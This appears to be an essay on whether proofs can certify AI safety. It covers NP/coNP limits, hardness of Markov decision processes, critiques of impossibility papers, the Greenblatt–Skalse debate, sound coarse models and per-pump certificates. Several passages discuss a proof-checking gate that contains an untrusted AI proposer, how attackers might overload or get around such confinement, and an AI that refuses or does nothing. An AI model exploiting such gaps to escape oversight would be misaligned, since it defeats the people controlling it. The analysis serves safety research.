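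NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof, meaning one that a program can check in polynomial time. coNP contains those for which every "no" has one. "Can the station flood within 24 hours?" is in NP, so "Is the station safe for 24 hours?" is in coNP. If the two classes were equal, every true safety claim of this kind would have a short certificate in some proof language. Most researchers expect the classes to differ, but nobody has proved it. Such a proof would also show that P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, differs from NP. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both published proofs of VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) reports that the Oxford researcher Varun Kanade thinks P ≠ NP still needs new methods.

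The short proof of danger relies on the 24-hour deadline. Thirty on-off switches can work as a binary counter that triggers a flood only after 2³⁰ steps, and a run that shows the flood has about a billion entries. Without a deadline, deciding whether a compactly described system can ever reach a bad state is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains the problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A PSPACE-complete problem is among the hardest of these, because every other problem in PSPACE translates into it in polynomial time.

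Probabilities also weaken the proof of danger. A single run that ends in a flood and has a probability of 10⁻¹² shows that a flood is possible, but not that its risk exceeds one in ten thousand. To show that, the engineer would need more than a hundred million different runs, each ending in a flood and each with that probability.

The length of a certificate also depends on the proof system. For example, 31 pumps can't be plugged into 30 sockets with at most one pump in each, and a proof that can use counting shows this in one line. According to Go Check Yourself's *Complexity theory and proof complexity* (2026), facts of this kind are exponentially hard to prove in weak proof systems, which include resolution, the style of reasoning behind most SAT solvers. A claim that needs a huge certificate in one proof system may therefore have a tiny one in another. But if NP ≠ coNP, no single proof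 system has short proofs for all true claims in coNP.

Until recently, researchers often made a stronger assumption, the exponential-time hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a list of conditions that each involve at most three true-or-false variables. The hypothesis held that, for some fixed c above zero, every algorithm needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables. OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it in October 2026. Anthropic's *A 2^{o(n)} Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a method, found by an internal research version of Claude, that also counts the solutions. OpenAI's method takes roughly 2 to the power n log log n/√(log n) steps, according to *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, a blog by the computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch.

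A record of such an algorithm's run is a certificate, so every contradictory list of this kind has a proof whose length grows more slowly than any exponential 2ᶜⁿ. The proof is still far too long to use. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even OpenAI's better version only does exhaustive search on inputs with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which covers every input that any computer could store. The refutation removes a common argument that certificates must grow exponentially, but it doesn't shorten any certificate in practice.

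### Which models are hard, and for which questions

Linear programming solves a Markov decision process in polynomial time if the process is written out state by state. Adding a deadline can make the problem hard. A deadline of one million hours takes only 20 binary digits to write, but a program that gives each hour its own copy of the states makes the model a million times larger. *On the Complexity of Value Iteration* (2018) proves that finding the best choice for a deadline written in binary is EXPTIME-complete, where EXPTIME is the class of problems solvable in exponential time. A proposer can sometimes avoid this problem by proving more than the specification requires. A supermartingale certificate for the risk of ever failing needs only one number per state, and it also bounds the risk of failing before any deadline. This works only if the risk of ever failing is within the specified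 limit.

The problem is harder for models with compact descriptions. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) defines a succinct Markov decision process by a Boolean circuit that returns any requested bit of any transition probability. Deciding whether some controller achieves a given value in such a model is EXPTIME-complete. A program can solve the problem by writing out all the states, and no method is fundamentally better in the worst case. Because P is known to differ from EXPTIME, this result rules out a polynomial-time method without any unproved assumption, unlike an NP-completeness result. It holds even when the next value of each variable depends on at most six inputs, so a station where each pump affects only a few neighbours may still be hard to analyse.

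Accepting an approximate answer doesn't always make the problem easier. The same paper proves that estimating a value within a fixed error is as hard as calculating it exactly, but the proof uses astronomically large rewards to magnify tiny differences in probability. A risk can't exceed 1, so that proof doesn't cover a limit such as one in ten thousand. Repeating the same job for ever would also magnify tiny differences in the station's risk. If some controller avoids all risk on every job, the lowest achievable probability of eventual harm is 0. If every controller leaves some risk on each job, however small, it is 1, so even a rough estimate would settle the hard question of whether a risk-free controller exists. But over one year, a risk of 10⁻¹⁸ per job remains negligible, so this kind of hardness is less worrying for a system with a realistic time limit.

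Checking a given controller is easier than finding the best one. If the controller has a compact description and the model has no nondeterminism, the problem drops from EXPTIME-complete to PSPACE-complete, which is still too hard for any known method in the worst case. Moreover, *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies* (2011) shows that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, some compactly described models have no optimal controller with a compact description.

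#### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network describes many uncertain quantities through small tables, each of which gives the probabilities for one quantity in terms of a few others. Dan Roth proved in 1996 that calculating exact probabilities in these networks is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in NP. Suppose 30 independent switches are each on or off with probability one half, and an alarm rings if they meet every condition on a list. The probability of the alarm is the number of settings that meet the conditions divided by 2³⁰, so anyone who can calculate it exactly can also count those settings.

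Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximating the probability is also NP-hard, but whether this matters depends on the kind of error allowed. Estimating the probability to within a factor of two requires distinguishing zero from 2⁻³⁰, and therefore determining whether any setting meets the conditions. Estimating it to within 0.01 either way is easy, because about 26,500 simulated runs are enough for 99 percent confidence.

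That shortcut fails once the controller has observed something. Suppose the alarm also rings if 60 fair coins all land heads, and it has just rung. If any setting of the switches meets the conditions, the switches almost certainly caused the alarm, because 60 heads are a billion times less likely than a single setting. If no setting does, the coins must have caused it. The probability that the switches are responsible is either almost 1 or exactly 0, so any estimate with an error below one half reveals whether a setting meets the conditions. Simulation doesn't help, because the alarm may ring only once in a billion runs. A controller that infers the state of its pumps from rare sensor readings needs probabilities of this kind.

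#### Partly observed processes and programs

In a partly observed Markov decision process, the controller sees only sensor readings and must choose each action based on all the readings so far. One yes-or-no reading an hour produces 2²⁴ possible histories in a day, about 17 million. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that finding the best controller is PSPACE-complete, even when the model lists all its states and the controller has no more steps than there are states. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that with no limit on the number of steps, it is undecidable whether some controller reaches a goal with more than a given probability, meaning that no program can answer correctly in every case, however long it runs.

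This result concerns the search for a controller, and a proposed controller can still be checked. Suppose the proposer supplies a controller with ten memory settings for a model with 1,000 states. Together they form an ordinary random system with at most 10,000 states, which a table of values can certify as before. Every true claim that some controller exceeds the required probability has a finite certificate, because a successful controller must already exceed that probability within some finite time. But no general method can calculate in advance how long the certificate may have to be, because a program could then decide the question by trying every certificate up to that length, which the result rules out.

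When world models can be arbitrary computer programs, no sound checker has a certificate for every true claim about them. Benjamin Kaminski and Joost-Pieter Katoen proved in 2015 that deciding whether a program that makes random choices halts with probability 1 is harder than the halting problem, which is already undecidable. No program can even list all the programs that do. If a sound checker had a certificate for each of them, a computer could produce this list by trying every certificate on every program, so every sound checker must lack certificates for some of them.

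For any given checker, some programs that stay within a bound on the probability of harm also have no certificate. If a program's risk exceeds the bound, a computer can detect this by following enough of the program's possible runs. If every program within the bound had a certificate, a computer could search for a certificate and follow the runs at the same time, and would always get an answer. That would make an undecidable question decidable. In a finite model, every true bound has a certificate, though it may be very long.

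### Impossibility papers aimed at AI safety

Several recent papers use results like these to argue that nobody can verify advanced AI. In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) considers a system with m yes-or-no inputs that can compute any function of them. Yao turns a logical formula into a system that acts unsafely exactly where the formula is false. One bad input proves such a system unsafe, but proving it safe means proving that the formula is true for all 2ᵐ inputs, so deciding whether the system is safe is coNP-complete.

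Yao extends the theorem to systems that may fail on a small share of inputs, provided this share is below 2⁻ᵐ, the share that one bad input makes up when inputs are m bits long. According to the paper, verification at a tolerance of one in a billion is intractable for any sufficiently complex system. This gets the condition backwards, because 2⁻ᵐ shrinks as the system grows. One in a billion is below 2⁻ᵐ only up to m = 29, and a computer can try all 537 million inputs of that length. From 30 bits on, a system with one bad input already meets the tolerance, so the proof no longer applies. The theorem does hold where every input must be safe, for instance because an adversary chooses the input.

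Some of Yao's other theorems are weaker. In one, Yao claims that any verifier needs exponential effort to detect a trap that depends on a secret key. But about half of all inputs trigger the trap, so 20 random tests would miss it only about once in a million times. Yao also claims that exactly 0 percent of a network's possible settings are safe, even with some tolerance for error. But in the paper's own sample of 50,000 random policies, 186 (0.372 percent) met the safety threshold.

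Agarwal (2026) argues in *No Certificate for Alignment* that no procedure for checking safety can be at once sound (never approve an unsafe system), complete (approve every safe one) and fast (run in polynomial time). If P ≠ NP, this follows for ordinary neural networks from known results on how hard they are to verify. For systems that can run any program, it follows from Rice's theorem, which states that no algorithm can decide any non-trivial property of what programs compute. Agarwal accepts that only the first, weaker result applies to deployed language models, because they have fixed context windows and finite precision.

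According to a second theorem in the paper, sound and fast procedures must be incomplete even if P = NP, because they can try only finitely many inputs. Agarwal's example is a classifier that outputs 1 whenever its input exceeds a threshold θ, and that counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Classifiers with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 agree on every input outside a narrow interval, so a verifier can't tell them apart by testing unless it tries an input in that interval. But the theorem's proof covers only procedures that treat the system as a black box, whereas a formal proof works from the system's description, where a verifier can read θ. The three-way conflict follows from the first theorem alone.

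The guarantee in guaranteed-safe AI has never included completeness. Its checker is sound and fast, but it rejects some safe actions. The checker also receives a certificate, which Agarwal's procedure does not. If every safe system had a short proof of safety, a fast checker given those proofs could be sound and still approve every safe system. Whether such proofs always exist depends on the relationship between NP and coNP, so P ≠ NP alone doesn't rule it out.

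Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, derives the same conflict without sampling. Checking is possible for one fixed finite environment but PSPACE-hard in the worst case, though Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges that not every specification is hard. Checking across all finite environments is undecidable. The proof relies on Trakhtenbrot's theorem, which states that no program can list all the logical statements that hold in every finite structure. No checker can therefore settle every statement of this kind, but many individual statements still have short proofs. A gate for actions also has to check only one claim about one model.

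The paper's more ambitious half deals with systems that rewrite themselves. It proves that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether a rewrite leaves its safety status unchanged, and concludes that no algorithm can decide whether the next version of a program already known to be safe will also be safe. The conclusion doesn't follow, and the paper's own example contradicts it. In that example, a program is "safe" if it gives an output for every input, and the rewrite deletes its output for every input except 0. The new version is never safe, so an algorithm that always answers "no" is always right. Whether the safety status changes is undecidable here because it depends on whether the first version was safe, which isn't given. Gumbau Mezquita also proves that a changing system can fool any verifier that checks its behaviour on finitely many inputs, but this again leaves out verifiers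 that read the program.

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, claims a limit that no amount of computation can overcome. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Hasan encodes an AI's input, its output and a safety policy as a string x, and uses P(x) to mean "the output complies". The theorem states that, for large enough n, a sound formal system can't prove the combined statement "P(x), and the complexity of x exceeds n". This is correct whatever P is, because the mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed in the 1970s that no such system can prove the second half.

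Hasan concludes that no verifier can certify every compliant case above some level of complexity. But the theorem doesn't prevent a checker from proving P(x), that x complies with the policy, which is all the checker needs to prove. Suppose x is a binary string and the policy requires its last digit to be 0. Half of all strings comply, which meets Hasan's assumption that compliant cases are plentiful, and most of those are about as complex as strings of their length can be. A checker can certify every compliant string by looking at its last digit.

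Hasan recommends attaching a proof to each case, which is already the approach in guaranteed-safe AI. If the claimed limit were real, this remedy would fail too, because a fixed program would still have to accept or reject the proofs.

### Offering only actions that come with a proof

These hardness results all apply to a solver or checker that must handle any model or program it is given. A proposer can instead choose an action that is easy to prove safe, so worst cases lead to more refusals rather than to harm.

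Yao defends worst-case analysis by arguing that a capable AI with bad goals will seek out edge cases. This is a good reason to worry about mistakes in the specification, but it has little bearing on how much computation checking takes. If an AI picks an action whose safety is too hard to determine, it can't supply a proof, so the checker rejects the action. The checker must also limit the length of the certificates it reads, or an attacker could keep it busy with very long ones.

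If NP ≠ coNP, any checker that reads only polynomial-length certificates must reject some safe actions, because coNP would equal NP if every safe action in a compact model with a 24-hour deadline had such a certificate. The checker will reject a safe action in infinitely many models, whatever proof language the designers choose. The argument doesn't show how common these cases are, or whether anyone would want to take the rejected actions.

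Experience with SAT solvers is encouraging. Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) notes that modern tools often solve practical cases of NP-complete problems well, and that NP-completeness is now a starting point for trying other approaches. It adds that people know how most well-designed programs work, even though Rice's theorem rules out understanding all programs. Structure that engineers build into a program often makes a proof easier to find.

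Hard cases can also be common. Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved in 1988 that almost every random list of three-variable conditions, if long enough to be contradictory, needs an exponentially long resolution proof to show the contradiction. Engineered systems have more structure than random lists, but a world model fitted to messy data may have less than a circuit diagram does.

Agarwal measured how much safe area is lost when a gate refuses whatever it can't certify, using a very small neural network with two inputs and 32 hidden units. The network was meant to keep its output at 0.5 or above throughout a square region. A fast and sound method, which pushes ranges of values through the network layer by layer, certified a box covering 49 percent of the region but failed on the next one tried, at 64 percent. This result probably overstates the loss. Splitting the region into smaller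 boxes usually tightens the bounds, and the network was only 95 percent accurate on a grid of test points, so some of the refused area may have been unsafe.

The share of safe actions that a checker refuses is a poor measure of how much usefulness is lost. Suppose an AI has 1,000 equally good safe actions, and each has a 1 percent chance of having a short certificate, independently of the others. The checker would refuse about 990 of them, but the chance that it refuses all of them is only about one in 23,000. If all 1,000 actions depend on the same intractable model of the weather, however, the checker may well refuse every one. Being able to choose which action to propose therefore helps the AI most when different actions need different proofs.

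The pumping station could face either situation. Suppose nobody can find a short certificate for all 30 pumps running together. On a dry day, the AI can propose running ten pumps and keeping the rest off. Ten pumps have 4¹⁰ joint states, about a million, and 7¹⁰ transitions, about 280 million, so a checker can go through them all. The station then empties its tanks in three batches instead of one, and the only drawback may be a delay of a few hours. In a storm that needs 25 pumps at once, the same checker can approve only plans that run too few pumps, so it refuses adequate plans when the town most needs them.

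## Whether a model too costly to run can still support proofs

A computer can simulate a day at the pumping station in a moment, even though the station has too many joint states to list. A single run of a detailed model of the storm above it might take hours on a supercomputer. When Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues announced their 2024 paper on the forum LessWrong, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued in the comments that the plan would probably fail because of models like this. He thought it very likely that nobody could build an interpretable world model that predicts the world as well as the AI does, even with vast amounts of AI labour. He was less confident, but also expected that checking proofs about such a model would be unworkable. He argued that the more computation a model takes to run, the harder it is to check proofs about it. If running it on many inputs is intractable,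 which he takes to be the default for detailed simulations, he is "very skeptical about proving anything about what it predicts".

The pump's certificate shows one way a slow model can slow down checking. To test V, the checker needs the probability of each possible next state from every state. If a simulation takes an hour to produce these probabilities for one state, a certificate with 1,000 states takes about six weeks to check. The checker can't use the proposer's figures instead, because the proposer is untrusted.

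Joar Skalse, who shares first authorship of the paper with Dalrymple, agreed that the proofs would be hard but thought they might still be workable. He wrote that engineers already do similar things for other software in complex settings, and that moderately capable AI may make the work much easier. He also argued that the world model need not predict as well as the AI, because it has to predict only the variables that matter to the safety specification, within the range of outputs the AI may produce. Cryptographers can prove a protocol unbreakable, under certain assumptions, without modelling the people who use it. Programmers can prove that a program will finish within fixed time and memory without predicting its inputs, and engineers can prove that a bridge will withstand an earthquake of a given size without modelling the climate. Skalse thought that claims such as "the AI will never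 communicate outside this trusted channel" might need equally little detail in the world model.

Greenblatt replied that conventional tools already handle cases like these. He wanted an interesting case in which those tools fail and a purpose-built world model succeeds. He also doubted that anyone could separate the safety variables from the rest of the world, since almost anything might influence them. Skalse suggested a detailed model of the human body, which people might use to prove whether a chemical is harmful to swallow. But he conceded that even if such a model existed today, nobody could run it at the necessary scale. His best example therefore depends on whether people can prove things about a model that takes too much computation to run often.

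### Hard to predict, easy to bound

A model that takes too much computation to run can sometimes still support proofs. A double pendulum, in which one rod swings from the end of another, moves chaotically, so tiny differences at the start soon lead to completely different paths. If an error doubled every second, an uncertainty of one nanometre would grow to about a metre in 30 seconds, and no measurement would be precise enough to predict where the pendulum will be in ten minutes.

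Suppose both rods are one metre long and weigh almost nothing, with equal weights at the joint and at the free end. Someone holds both rods out horizontally and lets go. Let h₁ and h₂ be the heights of the inner and outer weights above the pivot. Both start at 0 with no speed, so conservation of energy means that h₁ + h₂ can never rise above 0. The outer weight also can't be more than a metre above the inner one. So

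h₂ ≤ −h₁ and h₂ ≤ h₁ + 1, which add up to 2h₂ ≤ 1.

The outer weight never rises more than 50 centimetres above the pivot, so it can never hit a lamp 60 centimetres above the pivot. The proof also covers friction, which only removes energy. Energy does the same job here as V did for the pump, since neither can rise, though for V this holds only on average and for energy it holds in every run.

A worst-case limit can also replace a simulation. If a tank has 300 cubic metres of free space and its only inlet carries at most two cubic metres a minute, the tank can't overflow within 150 minutes, however heavy the storm. Engineers can also build such limits in. A battery controller might use a forecast that takes a day to compute, but if a limiter caps the controller's output at 50 kilowatts, engineers can prove that the cable won't overheat from the properties of the limiter and the cable alone.

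Greenblatt's "anything" is therefore too strong, but his doubt still applies to many claims that people would want to prove. If the lamp is lowered by 20 centimetres, to 40 centimetres above the pivot, energy no longer rules out a collision. A proof that the pendulum will miss the lamp for the next minute then has to follow the motion from every starting position consistent with the measurements, and after half a minute those paths may cover everywhere the pendulum can reach. The pendulum and its equations are the same as before, but the proof now requires an impractical calculation instead of three lines.

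Some computations have to be run in full to prove any claim of interest about their results. For example, a cryptographic hash function scrambles data so thoroughly that the only known way to learn the result is to compute it. If harm depended on the last digit after a billion rounds of hashing, an ordinary proof would have to retrace every round. Few physical systems behave like this, but the code an AI asks to run may.

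In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Ammann recommends the approach for fields that science understands well and that chaos doesn't dominate, such as electricity grids and supply chains. The pendulum example suggests a slightly less strict rule, because chaos matters only if the specification depends on details that chaos makes unpredictable.

### Replacing the model with a coarser one

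When the detailed model has no obvious shortcut, designers can replace it with a sound over-approximation, a simpler model that allows every behavior the detailed one allows. Ammann's example is a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, which can be accurate without being exact. Skalse similarly pointed out that someone who picks a building at random from anywhere on Earth can't guess its floor plan but can be almost certain that it has a door and a roof.

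Dalrymple and colleagues define the idea formally. The detailed model has a set of states X and a rule f : X → ΔX, which gives the probabilities of the next state. The coarse model has its own states A and its own rule g : A → ΔA. A relation a : X → P(A) links the two by listing the coarse states that describe each detailed state. The abstraction is sound if

f ∘ a ⪯ a ∘ g,

where each side reads from left to right. On the left, the detailed model takes a step and someone then looks up the coarse description of the result. On the right, someone looks up the coarse description first and the coarse model then takes the step. The sign ⪯ requires the right-hand route to allow everything that the left-hand route can produce.

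The four-state pump could itself be a coarse model. Suppose the real pump's wear level can be anywhere between 0 and 1, and a simulation of its fluid flow takes an hour to calculate the transition probabilities at one level. The designers group all wear levels below 0.3 as "normal" and all others as "degraded", then look for limits on these probabilities that hold throughout each group. At any normal level, the pump finishes within the hour with probability at least 0.90 and degrades with probability at most 0.02. At any degraded level, it fails with probability at most 0.10 and otherwise finishes.

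The certificate from the earlier example still passes, because its averages are now the worst cases for each group. V therefore doesn't rise on average in the detailed model either, and the bound of 0.0025 also holds there. Four numbers cover infinitely many wear levels, and the checker never runs the simulation.

However, the bound may be much too high. Suppose a new pump really degrades with probability 0.005 an hour, finishes with probability 0.915 and, once degraded, fails with probability 0.02. Its true risk is 0.0001/0.92, or about 0.00011, so the certified bound is 23 times too high. If the specification set a limit of 0.001, the checker would have to reject this safe pump, because the coarse model can't support any bound below 0.00217.

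A finer model may rescue it. Say the designers split "degraded" into lightly worn, with a failure probability of at most 0.03, and badly worn, with at most 0.10. From normal, the pump becomes lightly worn with probability at most 0.018 and badly worn with at most 0.002. Then V(normal) = 0.00081 passes, since the average next value is at most

0.018 × 0.03 + 0.002 × 0.10 + 0.08 × 0.00081 = 0.000805.

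Adding one state made the bound tight enough to meet the limit. Dalrymple recommended a method of this kind, interval MDP abstraction, in a discussion under *A list of core AI safety problems*. In this method, the coarse model is a Markov decision process (MDP) that has a range for each probability instead of a single value.

### Who pays for the proof of soundness

All of this assumes that a degraded pump's failure probability is at most 0.10 at every wear level, but each simulation run covers only one level. If engineers can prove that more wear never makes failure less likely, a single run at the highest level is enough to check the assumption. If they can prove only that the failure probability changes by at most 0.2 per unit of wear, they can run the simulation at wear levels 0.35, 0.45 and so on up to 0.95, which takes seven hours of computing. Every degraded wear level is then within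 0.05 of a simulated one, so adding 0.01 to the highest result gives an upper bound for all of them.

If the failure probability depends on ten such quantities, including temperature, pressure and the amount of grit in the water, the same spacing requires 7¹⁰ runs, about 280 million, which would take one computer 32,000 years. The margin for error also grows from 0.01 to 0.1. Greenblatt's argument applies fully here, because a coarse model that takes little computation to check still requires a proof about the detailed model, which takes a lot of computation to run. Unless someone finds a general argument, as with wear and failure, using the coarse model only moves the computation into that proof.

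In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, makes this complaint about world models in general. He argues that proposing a world model only shifts the problem to showing that the model matches reality closely enough. He would rather people spent the time listing threats and asking directly why each would or wouldn't be a problem. He also warns that conclusions about a neural network are irrelevant if they treat the computer's rounded numbers as exact. A sound abstraction would have to allow for every possible rounding error, which again loosens the bound.

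Like other checks made in advance, the soundness proof works for any number of controllers until the pump changes. But the proof needs its own certificate, or people relying on the coarse model must trust whoever made it.

Engineers often use coarse models without any such proof. Ammann describes a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The contact between the ball and the bat's soft rubber was the hardest thing to model, and the researchers approximated it with three extra springs. The approximation was good enough for the robot to beat most human players. Ammann acknowledges that the springs have no certified error bound, and suggests relying on a monitor and a backup controller instead. This is sensible engineering, but guaranteed-safe AI needs an abstraction that is provably sound as well as useful.

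Writing as davidad in *All of davidad's Comments + Replies*, Dalrymple agrees that someone must reduce infinitely many states to finitely many, that AI will have to learn most of these reductions, and that tighter bounds take more computing time. But he maintains that a computer can find sound bounds in finite time. If the bounds are too loose to justify trusting a controller, the controller stays contained, a failure he calls "a flop rather than a foom", where "foom" is slang for an AI's runaway self-improvement.

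Refusals may be safe, but that doesn't show that the method will be useful. "The probability of harm is at most 1" is a sound bound for any system, and it takes no time to find. davidad doesn't expect existing model-checking methods to scale well. He wants powerful AI to search for certificates that combine several kinds of argument, and he thinks the hard part is developing a framework for building world models out of parts. The next section examines that framework.

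### Coarse models that forbid too much

Fabien Roger, another AI safety researcher, asked what a formal world model would need in order to guarantee something very modest, that a screen correctly shows which Python program a computer is running. An attacker might tamper with the display using a zero-day, a software flaw the maker doesn't yet know about. Greenblatt used this case to argue that conservative models don't gain much. If the model can't distinguish safe code from code that exploits such a flaw, the checker can't let any code run. He thought telling them apart probably takes nearly as much intelligence as the AI has.

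The pump's V shows why conservatism can't help. If one coarse state covers both a harmless program and one certain to corrupt the display, V must be 1 for both. A finer model that separates the two kinds of program helps only if the proposer can prove which kind a program is.

Designers can avoid the problem by changing the computer. A small verified core could confine each program to its own memory and be the only software able to write to the display. The model would then need only one fact about programs, that none can write outside its own memory, and this would cover even attacks that nobody has thought of. Ammann cites seL4, a formally verified operating-system core, as evidence that such designs are possible, though she notes that they have taken a lot of skilled labour. Greenblatt agrees that checking an AI's code for specific weaknesses can improve safety.

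Confinement also has limits. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through physical properties of the hardware. In some memory chips, for example, repeatedly reading one row of cells can change the contents of the next row, so a model in which programs can't affect each other's memory isn't a sound over-approximation of such a chip. Confinement doesn't help either when the harm passes through a permitted channel. A program with permission to make payments can send money to the wrong person without exploiting any flaw, and proving that it won't requires a model of who should be paid.

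#### Testing whether a virus can enter a cell

Andrew Dickson, a critic whom Ammann answers, argues that the only way to predict precisely how a new virus will affect people is to simulate the virus and an entire human body for years. He points out that a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes of one very simple cell with about two billion atoms, whereas a human body has some 36 trillion cells. He also doubts that anyone could measure the starting state of such a simulation. A map of about one millionth of a human brain, which Google researchers completed in 2024, takes up 1.4 petabytes, so a map of the whole brain at that resolution would take up about a million times as much.

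Ammann replies that this kind of precision is unnecessary. Predicting how often a particular person will cough would indeed take an impossible amount of measurement and computation. But to guarantee that a virus won't infect people, she argues, it is enough to pair each protein the virus codes for with each protein on the surface of human cells, and model whether the viral protein can get the virus into the cell. Each model covers a patch of cell membrane with a radius of only about 100 nanometres.

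This would take far less computation. With 30 viral proteins and 5,000 human ones, there are 150,000 pairs, and each can be simulated independently. If each took an hour, a thousand computers would finish in just over six days. Hatfield-Dodds says that proving DNA safe for humans would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology, partly because nobody knows what much of the RNA in the human body does. A test of cell entry avoids that objection because it wouldn't require knowing what that RNA does, though it may still need the quantum chemistry that he thinks is far out of reach.

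Testing proteins only in pairs isn't sound, however. HIV normally enters a cell only after its envelope protein has attached to two human proteins in turn, CD4 and a co-receptor such as CCR5. Attaching to only one of them isn't enough, so a test for whether any single pair of proteins allows entry could pass HIV. Testing each viral protein against every combination of two human proteins would catch it, but would require about 375 million simulations, or 43,000 computer-years at an hour each. A stricter test, which rejects any viral protein that attaches to a human surface protein at all, would need far fewer simulations because it only has to check pairs.

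Ammann says that even the original test would rule out some helpful gene therapies, because many of them use a modified virus that must enter the patient's cells to deliver a gene. If the test looked only for attachment, she expects it would also flag many useful drugs. She proposes developing antibodies that neutralise each flagged protein, and refusing synthesis only where no antibody works. This makes the gate more useful, but someone must then establish that each antibody works, which is another claim about biology.

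Refusing some gene therapies is a much smaller loss than refusing all code. The test still lets through any sequence whose proteins can't get a virus into a cell, and doctors could send the refused therapies to a slower human review.

#### Human psychology

Messages to people may be closer to the case of software. A commenter on Ammann's post asked how anyone could produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology. A model that allowed every possible reaction to every message would be sound, but the checker would have to refuse all messages. Another commenter suggested assuming that people are safe from attacks that contain fewer than N bits of information. Counting bits would take almost no compute, but the guarantee would depend on N, and nobody knows a safe value for it. Ammann doesn't propose the approach for chatbots, or for problems that depend on individual behaviour unless that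 behaviour averages out over large numbers of people.

### The feasibility hypothesis

Dalrymple's 2022 plan assumes that computers will be able to prove useful bounds on a trained AI's behaviour in the world model, and soon enough to matter. He called this conjecture the Model-Checking Feasibility Hypothesis. In support, advocates noted in 2023 that the best tools could verify neural networks of about a hundred neurons in 2017 and about a million in 2022. Dalrymple also mentions a competition in which researchers proved that VGG16, a large image-recognition network, gives stable answers under certain small changes to its input.

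Hatfield-Dodds thinks the networks people care about are still far too big for verification tools to handle usefully, since even a small language model has a few billion parameters. Ammann largely agrees, but replies that guaranteed-safe AI doesn't involve proving anything about the large model. In Dalrymple's design, the large model proposes a much smaller network as the controller, and the proof is about how that smaller network behaves in the world model.

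This makes the network manageable but does not shrink the world model. A proof about an image classifier concerns one pass through the network, whereas a proof about a controller has to cover every situation its actions might lead to. The progress from a hundred neurons to a million is therefore weaker evidence for the hypothesis than it looks. The same advocates acknowledged in 2023 that model checking for learned controllers worked only in simple environments, and were unsure whether it would scale within a few years.

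davidad has put the chance that his whole architecture works in time at only about 30 percent, and expects that if it fails, the most likely reason will be an AI that does nothing. He thinks some ambitious tasks can avoid this, such as building robots that install solar panels without hurting animals or permanently altering existing structures. Hatfield-Dodds, commenting on Ammann's post, called it "risible" to claim that anyone can build over-approximations that are both sound and informative enough to be useful. He said he would love to see a demonstration project prove him wrong.

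## Certifying components separately and combining the results

A certificate with an entry for every joint state of the 30-pump station would need about 1.15 × 10¹⁸ entries. If the pumps don't affect one another, 120 numbers are enough. The proposer writes out the four values of the single-pump certificate V for each pump, and the value of a joint state is their sum:

W(s₁, …, s₃₀) = V(s₁) + V(s₂) + … + V(s₃₀).

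W is never negative. If any pump has failed, its term is 1, so W is at least 1 in every bad state. At the start, all 30 pumps are normal and W is 30 × 0.0025 = 0.075. If W never rises on average, the probability that any pump ever fails is at most 7.5 percent.

Calculating the average next value of W directly in the all-normal state would mean averaging over 3³⁰ next states. But the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages, so the checker can average each pump's term over its three next states, get 0.0022, and add the 30 results to get 0.066, which is below 0.075. The same holds in every other joint state, because W can't rise on average if none of its terms does. Thirty short checks, one for each pump, therefore establish all 4³⁰ inequalities.

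If the pumps fail independently, the exact probability is 1 − (1 − 0.00217)³⁰, or about 6.3 percent. The bound is higher partly because V has some slack and partly because it counts a run twice if two pumps fail in it.

Adding the pumps' certificates together also makes changes to the model easier to handle. When a worn seal doubled the degraded pump's chance of failing, its V(normal) had to rise to about 0.0044. If this happens to one of the 30 pumps, the checker repeats one short check and the station's bound rises from 7.5 to 7.7 percent. However, the pumps have to share the risk the specification allows. If the limit for the whole station is one in ten thousand, each pump's share is only one in 300,000 on average.

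### Redundancy and shared causes

The sum doesn't require the pumps to be independent. Suppose they all degrade together in a power surge, which has a probability of 0.02 each hour. Each pump still degrades with probability 0.02, whatever state the others are in, so the bound of 7.5 percent holds.

Independence matters when engineers rely on a spare. Suppose a flood happens only if two particular pumps both fail. The sum of their certificates starts at 0.005 and reaches 2 when both have failed, which bounds the risk at 0.0025, the same as for one pump. Multiplying the certificates gives a much lower figure, because V(s₁) × V(s₂) starts at 0.0025², or about one in 160,000, and is 1 when both have failed. But the average of a product equals the product of the averages only if the two pumps' hourly changes are independent. If a shared cause always takes both pumps through the same states, they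 both fail with probability 0.00217, about 350 times the figure from multiplying.

A shared cause that persists can also make the sum invalid. For example, a storm may raise every pump's chance of degrading for hours. The proposer can add the weather to the model, but V then needs separate values for each kind of weather. With ten shared yes-or-no causes, the four numbers per pump become 4,096, and with 40 they become more than four trillion.

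### When one pump disturbs another

Now suppose that pumps 1 and 2 share a drain. While pump 2 is degraded, pump 1 degrades with probability 0.20 instead of 0.02 and finishes with probability 0.72 instead of 0.90. Pump 1's old certificate fails, because in that situation its average next value from normal is

0.72 × 0 + 0.08 × 0.0025 + 0.20 × 0.1 = 0.0202,

eight times the permitted 0.0025.

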